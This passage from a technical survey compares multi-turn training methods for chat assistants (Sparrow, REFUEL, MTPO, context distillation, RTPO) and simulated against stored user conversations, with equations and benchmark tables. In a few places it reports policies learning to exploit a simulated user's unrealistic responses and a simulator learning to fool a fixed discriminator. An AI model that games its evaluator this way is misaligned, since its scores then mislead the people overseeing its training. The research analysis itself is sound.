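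The guarantee also compares π with β, so it helps little if the new model is already better than β. In the "are you sure?" example, if the better model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training on β's prefixes with β's values will still teach it to always revise, and its return will fall from 1.6 to 1.0. The theorem still holds, since 1.0 is no worse than β's return. Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues avoid this problem by deploying the current policy before every step, but that requires new conversations.

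## How do methods regenerate the earlier turns during training?

If the new policy rewrites its earlier turns, the conversation also needs new user messages, because the stored ones respond to the old model. Real people can write them between training runs. A language model playing the user can write them during a run, so that the prefixes stay current as the policy changes. The methods also differ in whether they train the policy on each reply's own score or on how the conversation turns out.

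### Two designs from 2022

Bai and colleagues regularly gave their crowdworkers an updated model to talk to, so each new batch of conversations contained a newer model's turns and people's real reactions to them. The prefixes stayed fixed within a training run, however, which made them at least as old as the latest round of collection.

Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters and access to web search, went through a similar cycle. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had raters talk to the current model, trained reward models on their judgments, improved the policy against those reward models, and gave the improved policy back to the raters. They also found a way to make new prefixes in the middle of a run. The training program keeps a buffer of unfinished conversations and repeats four steps:

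1. Draw a conversation from the buffer.
2. Have Sparrow write the next statement, as the assistant, the user or the author of a search query. (A program fetches the search results.)
3. Score the statement with the reward models and update the policy.
4. If the statement is valid and scores above a minimum, put the extended conversation back in the buffer, up to a limit of 12 statements.

A statement Sparrow has just written can therefore appear in the prefix of a later one. The starting points are questions from a dataset of questions people have asked online, hostile questions from a language model prompted to attack Sparrow, and annotators' conversations cut off at a random point. The annotators' conversations still include assistant turns from earlier models, so the prefixes mix old text with Sparrow's own.

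Even the part that Sparrow wrote differs from its real conversations. The buffer accumulates over the run, so some statements come from versions of the policy several updates back. The minimum score removes the worst replies, so Sparrow gets less practice at recovering from its worst mistakes. The preference model that rewards the assistant's replies also rewards the simulated user's messages, although real users don't try to write the messages that raters like best.

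Training with the buffer also still optimizes single turns. Each training episode is one statement, and the reward covers only that statement, so an early question earns no reward for leading to a better answer later. In the dinner example, Sparrow could learn to handle a conversation in which it had asked about allergies, but nothing would encourage it to ask.

Glaese and colleagues found that adding hostile conversations to the mixture of prefixes reduced how often Sparrow broke its rules when people tried to provoke it. This shows that the choice of prefixes matters, but the added conversations also changed what the prefixes were about, not just who had written the assistant's turns.

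### REFUEL: one prefix, two endings

REFUEL, the method that did best in the controlled tests above, corrects both the prefix distribution and the horizon. Gao and colleagues built its training data as follows:

1. Take an opening request from the dataset, draw a conversation length H between one and five turns, and pick a turn h within it.
2. Have the current policy, π_t, hold the whole conversation with a simulated user.
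3. Return to the prefix s just before reply h. Have π_t write a second reply there and finish the conversation again.
4. Score both finished conversations with a reward model.
5. Once every opening request has produced a pair, train the next policy, π_{t+1}, on the differences in score. Then start again with that policy.

The original conversation supplies the prefix and one of the two endings, so only the other ending has to be generated. The same policy generates both replies at turn h from the same prefix, and that policy and the simulated user generate any later turns.

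The loss in step 5 follows from a familiar problem. Each round looks for the policy with the highest long-run value that stays close to the current one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_t},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)\,] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Q^{π_t}(s, y) is the average final reward if the assistant sends y and π_t writes the rest. The best policy has the same form as in ordinary preference training:

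$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid s)\,\exp(Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)/\lambda)}{Z(s)}$$

Computing the normalising term Z(s) would require the value of every possible reply to s, which is out of the question. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} = Q^{\pi_t}(s,y) - \lambda \log Z(s)$$

As in DPO, Z(s) depends only on the prefix, so subtracting the same equation for a second reply, y′, to the same prefix cancels Z(s). If the replies followed different prefixes, two different values of Z would remain.

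The long-run values are unknown too, but the final reward of a finished conversation is an unbiased estimate of them. Writing τ and τ′ for the two finished conversations, the loss is

$$\left[\lambda\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right) - \big(r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big)\right]^2$$

One conversation is a very noisy measure of a reply's value. A squared loss still works because its best fit is the average of the targets. Suppose that conversations starting with the allergy question end with a reward of 0.9 half the time and 1.7 the other half, while those starting with a menu always end with 1.2. The question then loses by 0.3 in half of the pairs and wins by 0.5 in the rest, so the best fit is the average difference, 0.1 in the question's favour. If a method recorded only which conversation won, the two replies would be rated equal,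 because each wins half of the pairs.

With λ at 0.1, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of asking by e, or about 2.7. A policy that asked 2% of the time would ask about 5% of the time after one round, just as it would under an offline penalty of the same strength. But the next round measures the penalty from the new policy instead of the old log. If the values stayed the same, the policy would ask 13% of the time after two rounds and 75% after five. The values would change as well, though, because a policy that asks more often gets more training in using the answers.

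Subtracting one reply's value from the other's also makes the regression easier. If the user is already annoyed by turn 4, both endings will probably score badly, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two scores have in common. Gao and colleagues prove, for a simple class of policies, that fitting only the differences needs weaker assumptions than a standard method that fits the long-run values themselves.

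### What the theorem guarantees

Gao and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares REFUEL's policies with any other policy π* that meets a coverage condition. The ratios are the earlier C_s, for prefixes, and C_y, for replies, with REFUEL's own policies π_t in place of β in the denominators. Both have to be finite in every round. The theorem also assumes that the regression succeeds on average: for prefixes and replies from π_t, the expected squared error in the difference between two long-run values is at most ε. If the first policy picks its replies uniformly at random and λ is suitable, then at least one of the policies from T rounds satisfies

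$$J(\pi_t) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - O\!\left(H\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\epsilon\,C_y\,C_s}\,\right]\right)$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks with more rounds, and the second shrinks with a better fit. With coverage ratios of 30 and 2 and a squared error of 0.0001, the second term is about 0.08 per turn, ignoring the constant hidden in the O. Because ε is under a square root, halving that term requires cutting the squared error to a quarter.

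For fixed ratios and a fixed ε, the bound grows in proportion to the conversation's length, not its square. A good start is still necessary. If π_t almost never asks a clarifying question, C_y is very large for any π* that usually asks one, and the guarantee is weak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind don't explore strategically and so can't be expected to find the best policy overall.

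The theorem also doesn't predict how a real run will go. The proof's constant includes √(ln Y), where Y is the number of possible replies. For replies of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, that factor is about 59, and the first term would stay large for many thousands of rounds. Gao and colleagues ran two rounds, starting from a capable chat model instead of a random one. That should help a great deal, but the theorem doesn't show how much, so the practical case for REFUEL rests on the win rates.

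### MTPO: preferences between whole conversations

REFUEL needs a numerical score for each finished conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses only preferences between two whole conversations with the same starting point. Its preference model directly predicts which conversation is better, without assuming that each has a score. This matters because scores can't represent circular preferences, such as those of a judge who prefers conversation A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its brevity.

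Without scores there may be no single best conversation, so MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization) looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, apart from the usual penalty for moving away from π_ref. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Each update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\lambda\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\lambda\eta}\; \exp(\eta\,Q_t(s,y))$$

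where η is the step size and Q_t(s, y) is the chance that a conversation continuing from s with y beats one by the current policy, minus the KL penalties still to come. The policy is its own opponent, which is what "self-play" means here. In Sparrow's case, the term means that the model also plays the user. MTPO leaves the user's part to a separate model.

In MTPO, the opposing conversation starts from the first turn, not from s. A reply at turn 4 therefore has to lead to a conversation that beats the policy's conversations in general, including those whose first three turns were different. REFUEL, by contrast, compares two continuations of the same prefix. Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO's policies converge to the equilibrium, with the KL distance to it shrinking in proportion to 1/t after t updates, but the proof assumes exact values and a policy that can choose separately for every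 prefix.

MTPO generates new prefixes during training. At every iteration, the program draws a batch of starting contexts, and the current policy holds two complete conversations with the simulated partner from each one. Only the preference model comes from data collected beforehand. Gao and colleagues describe their MT-MIXED variant, which continues stored prefixes, as similar to a baseline in Shani and colleagues' paper. That baseline can't be MTPO, but MT-MIXED does resemble one of the single-turn methods that the paper compares with MTPO.

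In the main experiment, the policy is a teacher who has to explain a topic to a student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and judged which ones were better. Small T5 models, with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, then learned to play both roles. "Single-turn RLHF" in the table means that the judge compared two replies at one turn and predicted which would lead to the better conversation. "Multi-turn RLHF" learns a score from comparisons of whole conversations. Each figure is the share of 1,000 conversations that the judge preferred:

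| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

These results are for MTPO-τ, a variant that generates conversations from a blend of the current policy and π_ref. It did better than the basic version, possibly because the blend produces more varied conversations.

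The table is good evidence that judging whole conversations helps, and the advantage grew with model size. It doesn't test old prefixes against new ones, because the comparison changes what the feedback covers. The judge in these tests also provided the training preferences, so a different judge might have found smaller differences. Shani and colleagues disclose this overlap and say agreement with Gemini was the goal.

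They also tried a single-turn baseline in which the program finished the conversation after each of the two replies and the judge compared the endings. Multi-turn RLHF still beat it in 59% of conversations, this time with a smaller model as the judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that the baseline's labels become biased as the policy changes, because they reflect how an earlier version of the policy would have finished the conversation. For the same reason, the values of a stored log guarantee only one step of improvement.

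In a second experiment, the policy sold cars to a simulated customer, and the sale price gave an exact score for each conversation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price scored 58.4. MTPO scored 57.1 with preferences computed from the price and 58.6 with a preference model trained on stored comparisons, while RLHF with a reward model trained on such comparisons scored 53.2. MTPO therefore did about as well by comparing whole conversations as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the exact score.

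### A teacher that sees the whole request

All of these methods need a reward or a judge. In distillation, the model instead learns from a teacher model's probabilities for every next token. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, apply distillation to a common failure in which a model solves a problem stated all at once but fails to solve it when the same facts arrive over several messages. They trace part of this failure to the model's own early replies, which contain guesses that it later treats as facts.

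Their method, canonical-context distillation, uses two copies of one model. The student sees the real conversation h, early guesses included. The teacher stays frozen and sees only c, a single clean prompt with all the user's information. The student writes the final answer, and the teacher rates the student's text token by token as if it were answering the clean prompt. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big)$$

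where π₀ is the teacher, T is the length of the answer and y_{<t} is what the student has written so far. In the dinner example, the teacher would read one request for cheap dinners without peanuts, while the student would have its own peanut recipes in view. If the student began to repeat one of them, the teacher would give those words a low probability and training would discourage them.

The loss covers only the final answer. Otherwise, a teacher given information about the user's allergy would penalise the student's first menu for not accounting for it, even though the user hadn't mentioned it yet.

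Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 split-up maths problems. In the test, the trained model wrote all the assistant turns itself. The figures are scores out of 100:

| Training | Maths, all at once | Maths, over several turns | Five other kinds of task, over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuning on final answers | 93.3 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 91.3 | 74.8 | 34.9 |
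| Canonical-context distillation | 90.2 | 82.5 | 49.8 |

Other models gained much less in maths, with 7.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7 for Qwen3-4B, although both improved by more than nine points on the other tasks.

The method's full name is canonical-context on-policy distillation, but it is only partly on-policy. The current student writes the final answer, while the earlier turns come from the starting model and apparently stay fixed during training. By the definition used here, that makes it static-prefix training with a very close β. The fine-tuned model in the table learned from the same conversations and gained nothing in maths, so the improvement comes from what the student learned to do with the prefixes, not from the prefixes alone.

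In another test that supports this, Lin and colleagues gave the models a complete maths problem followed by a wrong solution in an assistant turn. The original model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the distilled model's fell only to 89.3%. Both models read the same inserted text, so the distilled model's higher accuracy can't come from writing better early turns. It also doesn't seem to ignore its earlier turns altogether, because it kept its accuracy on a test that required information from one of them.

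The approach fixes the user's messages in advance, so it doesn't need a simulated user. This works when the messages are pieces of one problem, but it wouldn't work when they depend on the assistant's replies, as with the user who reacts to the peanuts. Training also passes on the teacher's errors, since the teacher has no knowledge beyond the starting model's.

### When the teacher knows what the student has to find out

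*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version in which the teacher has information the student lacks. Its tasks involve robots and simple grid worlds, not language assistants. For example, a robot might have to find a cube by touch while the teacher knows where the cube is. The teacher never searches, so imitating it directly doesn't teach the student to search.

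The ASTEROID method has the student attempt the task and puts the record of its attempts in its context. The teacher then performs the whole task with the cube in the same place, and the student learns to predict the teacher's actions from its own record. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors and the student has tried door A without success. In the training examples with that record, the teacher goes to B or C, never to A, so the student learns to rule out A even though nobody demonstrated a search. By ruling out each door that fails, the student needs two tries on average, compared with three if it forgot its failures.

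Like DAgger, this method collects the student's own histories, and it has a similar guarantee. If the student's average error on these histories is ε, its shortfall over K attempts, compared with an ideal version of this strategy, is at most proportional to εK. If something else collects the histories in advance, the shortfall can grow as εK².

But Poddar and colleagues contrast ASTEROID with DAgger, in which the teacher corrects the student at every step of the student's path. As the student walks towards the doors, the teacher points left in one training example and right in another, depending on where the prize is. The student learns the average and may change direction at every step. In ASTEROID, the student imitates a whole path by the teacher, so it learns to pick a door and keep going. DAgger did worse than plain imitation in their experiments. When a simulated arm had to find and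 lift a cube using only its sense of touch and its last action, ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time and plain imitation about 48%.

An assistant faces a similar problem when the user knows something it doesn't. Poddar and colleagues note that with this method, the student can't learn to gather information through actions the teacher never takes. A teacher who already knew about the allergy would never ask about it. An assistant trained this way would probably learn to offer a different menu after each complaint, when it would be better to ask a single question.

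### What new conversations cost

The methods differ a lot in how much text they generate for each training example. The table assumes conversations with five assistant replies and counts the user's messages after the opening. LT-MIXED, Gao and colleagues' version of static-prefix training, is there for comparison:

| Method | Assistant replies generated | Replies trained | New user messages | Who wrote the earlier assistant turns |
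|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-MIXED | 2 | 2 | 0 | Another model |
| REFUEL | 8 on average | 2 | 6 on average | The policy at the start of the round |
| MTPO | 10 | 10 | 8 | The current policy |
| Canonical-context distillation | 1 | 1 | 0 | The starting model |

Sparrow doesn't fit the table neatly, because each example is a single statement and the model trains on the user's statements too. Sparrow gets a new prefix with almost no extra computation, since it reuses text it had to generate anyway.

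REFUEL's conversations ranged from one to five turns, which lowers its averages to five replies and three user messages per opening request. With about 64,000 opening requests, each round still requires some 190,000 messages from a simulated user with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the policy has. MTPO uses more of its generated text for training because it updates the policy on every reply, but it then has to estimate how much each reply contributed to the outcome. This requires a second network to estimate the value of each prefix, which takes up memory.

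REFUEL's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need a second network to estimate value. Gao and colleagues left PPO out of their experiments because of the memory its value network requires, so we don't yet know how the two methods compare on the same conversations. Training Sparrow involved running five large models at once. To fit them in memory, Glaese and colleagues froze the lower 64 layers, shared them across all the models, and trained only the top 16. If each model kept its own top layers, memory had to hold 144 layers instead of 400.

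Regenerating earlier turns also takes time. A program can generate thousands of single replies in parallel, but each turn of a conversation has to wait for the one before. REFUEL generates a whole round of data before training on it, so its prefixes become outdated as the policy changes during the round. MTPO generates new conversations at each iteration, which keeps its prefixes more current but makes generation part of every update. Even with small models, learning from a ten-turn conversation took about ten seconds on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

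Overlapping generation and training saves time but causes another mismatch. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that short conversations finish first and are used to update the policy while long ones are still in progress. The long conversations then contain replies from an outdated policy, and PPO's limits on individual tokens don't correct for this. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that one or two updates of lag did little harm, but the prompts in their experiments stayed the same, whereas in a conversation the lag affects the prefixes as well as the replies.

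RTPO (Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization), which Li and colleagues designed for agents that use tools, trains the turns of each conversation in reverse order. For the last turn, it generates several replies to the same prefix, compares their final rewards and updates the policy. It then does the same for the turn before, using the updated policy to write the rest of each conversation. The reward for an early reply therefore reflects how the updated policy would continue from it.

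However, the prefixes for the later turns were written before the earlier turns improved, so the policy may no longer reach the conversations on which its last turn was trained. The guarantee also assumes that each turn's policy is frozen once trained, although in a language model the same parameters produce every turn. Generation still takes a lot of compute. With seven alternatives at each of five turns, RTPO generates 110 replies, counting the original conversation, and trains on 35 of them.

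## Are simulated users better than real but outdated conversations?

A trainer must accept a mismatch with either stored conversations, in which real users were responding to another assistant, or regenerated ones, in which a simulated user responds to the new policy.

Neither option is clearly better. In the most direct comparison so far, training on stored prefixes beat training against a model told to play a user, and tied with training against a model that had learned from real users' messages. But the tie was on a benchmark that suits stored prefixes, and the study's human participants never tried the assistant trained on those prefixes.

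### How far can a simulated user mislead training?

Wang and colleagues bound the error in their Theorem 3.2. Their Theorem 3.1 compares two assistants talking to the same users, whereas this one compares two kinds of user talking to the same assistant. Let δ_h be the average difference between the simulator's and real users' probabilities for the message after reply h, in real conversations with π. It is calculated in the same way as the deviation ε between two assistants. Then

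$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{h=1}^{H} (H - h + 1)\, \delta_h$$

The proof follows the same steps as that of Theorem 3.1, except that the two sets of conversations diverge because of the user's messages, not the assistant's replies. It assumes that both sets start from the same openings.

The bound can be slightly tighter if the reward depends only on each reply and what came before it. The user's message after the last reply then doesn't affect the reward, so the factor H − h is enough. The bound then has the same form as the earlier one on how misleading a static-prefix score can be, with the simulator's error δ in place of the assistant's deviation ε.

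The choice therefore depends partly on whether the new assistant differs more from the old one than the simulated user differs from a real one. The theorem can't settle this, because both differences are probably close to their maximum of 2 in practice.

The two errors also have different consequences. A simulated conversation at least includes the effects of early replies, so a good clarifying question can earn credit. But δ describes one fixed policy, and training keeps changing the policy to raise its score. Some replies will score well only because the simulator responds to them unrealistically. Wang and colleagues give the example of a simulated user who accepts a badly flawed edit that a real person would reject. The assistant can learn to exploit such responses, but it can't influence the user messages in a stored prefix.

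### Playing a user and learning from users

The most common simulator is a role-playing one: an ordinary assistant model with instructions to behave like a user. A learned simulator is a model fine-tuned on the user's side of real conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained one called UserLM on WildChat as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads each complete conversation and summarises the user's goal in general terms.
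2. The new model learns to predict each user message from the goal and the conversation so far.
3. After the last assistant turn, it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

UserLM was trained on just over a million examples from about 344,000 conversations. It worked better when training started from a base model instead of an assistant. Assistants learn to be clear, thorough and cooperative, which many users are not, and the paper reports that better assistants make worse simulated users.

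The choice of simulator can change how capable an assistant looks. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. The drop may not be entirely due to realism. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) shows UserLM ending a conversation before stating all its requirements, so the assistant couldn't meet the ones it never received.

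Tests that include real users give a better standard for judging simulated ones. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of the tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with real users. When three frontier models played the user, the agent completed 82.4% to 84.4%. With every simulator built specifically to imitate users, its completion rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users.

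Role-playing models aren't always too easy, though. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service chats in which 51.2% of real customers left their contact details. General-purpose models playing the customer left them in 5.8% to 79.7% of chats, depending on the model.

### A direct comparison on WildChat

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the same rubric and the same two language models as judges for every copy. One copy, called STATIC, trained on stored WildChat prefixes and received a score for each reply. The others held conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user and received one score for the whole conversation. All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

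- RPUSER1 plays the user from the opening message onward.
- RPUSER2 starts from a real user's opening message and plays the rest.
- RPUSER3 also gets a persona, such as an impatient user.
- SFTUSER is a learned simulator, fine-tuned on about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

The main test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations kept out of the training data. The assistant reads each conversation up to the last user message and writes one reply. Three other language models check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

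| Training | Requirements met | STATIC's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 67.9% |
| With RPUSER1 | 53.6% | 63.0% |
| With RPUSER2 | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| With RPUSER3 | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| With SFTUSER | 61.5% | 49.3% |
| STATIC | 61.0% | – |

The win rates have margins of 2.6 to 2.8 points, so STATIC clearly beat all three assistants trained with role-playing simulators and tied with the one trained with SFTUSER. In the role-playing runs, the policy wrote its own earlier turns and the reward covered the whole conversation, but those two corrections together didn't make up for an unrealistic user.

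Suh and colleagues also had the assistants hold full conversations with each simulator, and with SFTUSER2, a learned simulator that none of them had met in training. It came from later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The figures are judges' scores out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | No training | STATIC | Trained with RPUSER3 | Trained with SFTUSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
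| RPUSER1 | 68.5 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| RPUSER2 | 63.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| RPUSER3 | 63.1 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| SFTUSER | 60.9 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| SFTUSER2 | 61.1 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with SFTUSER scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than STATIC with every simulator, a lead that exceeds the sampling error of a few tenths of a point. STATIC still achieved between 91% and 96% of that assistant's improvement over the untrained model, even though it never held a conversation in training. By this measure, old prefixes and a single-turn objective together reduced the improvement only slightly.

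### What the comparison leaves open

WildBench is a fixed-prefix benchmark. The earlier assistant turns come from OpenAI's models, and the test ends after one reply, which is exactly the format STATIC trained on. On such a benchmark, a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer that would follow, and an assistant isn't penalised for getting confused by its own earlier mistakes. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this favours STATIC, so a tie on WildBench is a fairly good result for the learned simulator.

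WildBench scores closely track people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models (r² = 0.94). But that correlation is across models in general, and it might not hold for a model trained on the benchmark's own format.

We also can't tell from this comparison why the assistant trained with SFTUSER did better in full conversations. Its training differed from STATIC's in who wrote the earlier assistant turns, who wrote the user's messages and how much of the conversation the reward covered. Suh and colleagues suspect that STATIC's single-turn objective explains the difference. Gao and colleagues did separate the source of the earlier turns from the reward's span in an ablation, and found that correcting each gave about equal gains.

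The tie may also depend on the size of the simulator. Assistants trained with learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the WildBench requirements. The last figure is 3.8 points above STATIC's, or about three standard errors, even though this kind of test favors STATIC. Suh and colleagues don't report a head-to-head win rate for that pair, and each figure comes from one trained assistant, so this is only suggestive. Larger role-playing simulators brought no significant gain.

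Their human study would have been the natural place to settle the question. It had 283 participants, each of whom worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns with two of three assistants:

| Comparison | Win rate with people | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with SFTUSER against untrained | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with SFTUSER against trained with RPUSER1 | 57.3% | 63.9% |
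| Trained with RPUSER1 against untrained | 50.6% | 55.4% |

STATIC wasn't among the three. The margins were five to ten points smaller with real people than on WildBench, although the tasks also differed. STATIC's 67.9% against the untrained model might therefore shrink with real people too.

Even this study didn't test each assistant purely on its own conversations. Participants saw two replies at every turn and continued from the one they preferred, so each assistant often had to continue from the other's replies. A clean test would give each participant a single assistant for the whole conversation and include STATIC.

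The study also covered only writing tasks. On WildBench, the advantage of training with SFTUSER rather than RPUSER1 was largest in creative writing (12.9 points) and not significant in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that problem-solving ability matters more in those areas than interaction with the user.

### Wang and colleagues' maths and editing tests

Wang and colleagues compared similar options on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. In MATH-Chat, the assistant helps a simulated student with a hard maths problem over up to seven exchanges. In the editing task, it works on a document with a simulated user, and the BLEU score measures how closely the resulting wording matches a target text.

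| Training | Maths, % correct | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| CollabLLM, offline version | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 |
| Stored prefixes | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The uncalibrated simulator is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model given only instructions to play the user. The calibrated one is the same model after fine-tuning on user messages. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, each with 200 test problems.

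The clearest result in favour of simulation is in maths, where the calibrated simulator scored 6.5 points higher than stored prefixes, a difference of 13 problems out of 200. In editing, the same two runs differ by 0.8 points, well within their spreads. The two simulators' maths scores also overlap.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interactive training consistently beats training on stored prefixes, but their editing results contradict this. On editing, the assistant trained with the uncalibrated simulator scored 7.7 points below the one trained on stored prefixes and 6.1 points below the model with no training. They report that such simulators tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one too soon. That may explain the drop, but they mainly discuss the maths results.

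The calibration also differs from its description in the main text, which refers to "real human multi-turn interactions". According to the appendix, the fine-tuning data came from conversations in which Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user with the untrained Gemma model. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers, so the calibrated simulator is a small model trained to imitate the test user. The results show that practising with such an imitation helps in the test, but not that calibration made the simulator more human.

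The static run's user messages also came from Qwen3-235B, and its assistant turns apparently came from the model that training started from, so it didn't use real but outdated conversations either. Its prefixes were closer to those in the test than an old chat log would be. As in Suh and colleagues' study, the reward horizon changed along with the prefixes.

CollabLLM, a 2025 method by Shirley Wu and colleagues, rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with DPO on stored data and found no gain in maths. Rewarding a reply's later effects may be of little use if both the prefixes and the replies are off-policy. But the result is weak evidence of how well CollabLLM can work, because Wang and colleagues were testing a competing method, and they elsewhere describe CollabLLM as training on live conversations with a role-playing simulator.

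### Do better simulators train better assistants?

Later work gives a smaller estimate of the advantage of learned simulators over role-playing ones. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Suh and colleagues had also used in a second set of runs. Both teams tested on WildBench. These are the percentages of requirements met, with RPUSER2 as the closest match among Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulators:

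| Study | Role-playing simulator | Learned simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 37.8 | 42.9 | 5.1 |
| Naous, Boutilier and colleagues | 39.8 | 40.6 | 0.8 |

The later study used simulators with 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. It also used different judges and gave a reward at every turn. The difference in size could matter, since learned simulators gained more from scale in Suh and colleagues' tests.

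Naous, Boutilier and colleagues also trained a simulator to write a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each new message. The assistant trained with those ratings as the reward met 41.4% of the requirements, only slightly more than in the other runs. But training took less than half the computation because it no longer needed a separate judge. The study did not include a run on stored prefixes.

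Phan and colleagues found a clearer benefit for agents. They trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on people's reports of what they were thinking as they chatted. They also trained it to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as gradually changing the requirements. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held with all nine users in the test, none of which had taken part in training, but the result is less convincing because all nine were simulated.

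The newest simulators are also much better by the standards set for them. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 to convey its whole goal and to sound like a real user. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell its messages from real ones, and UserLM-2.0 earns a reward for fooling it. The discriminator needs regular retraining, because when it stayed fixed, UserLM-2.0 learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns.

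Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it covers at least 80% of the goal, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the goal, and passes at least one of three tests for human-sounding text. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, Suh and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model.

The simulator that tied with stored prefixes on WildBench produces mostly invalid conversations by this measure. The test is demanding because it gives equal weight to goals with one requirement and goals with seven. Still, the result suggests that simulators could improve a lot, whereas WildChat's assistant turns will become more outdated. But the figures describe the simulated conversations, not an assistant trained on them.

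### Learned simulators inherit the old model's influence

A simulator trained on chat logs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learns how people responded to those models, but then has to respond to prefixes those models would seldom have produced, so the covariate shift affects the simulated user too. Suh and colleagues warn that a changing policy may lead to conversations where the simulator becomes unrealistic, and then exploit the simulator's errors. Their results with SFTUSER2, which learned from users of newer models, are somewhat reassuring, but SFTUSER2 is itself a simulator.

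The summary of the user's goal can also reflect the old assistant's behaviour. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses simulators that receive a label drawn from a complete logged conversation. Suppose a shop's assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations carry the label "made a purchase". A new assistant that always recommends the first item would make a sale 80% of the time with real customers. But if the simulator draws its labels at the old rate and acts them out, the new assistant appears to make a sale only 50% of the time.

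Goals extracted from whole conversations, as in SFTUSER and UserLM, could leak information in the same way. In the dinner example, the extracted goal might be to get cheap dinners and have the peanuts removed. The simulated user might then complain about peanuts even if the assistant had asked about allergies first. Keeping the extracted goal general reduces this risk but may not remove it.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose giving the simulator only facts that were settled before the conversation, such as the allergy itself or a lack of patience. Another option is to have the simulator update the user's mood and aims at each turn based on the conversation so far, so that frustration can grow or fade depending on how the new assistant behaves.

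### Short simulated continuations of real conversations

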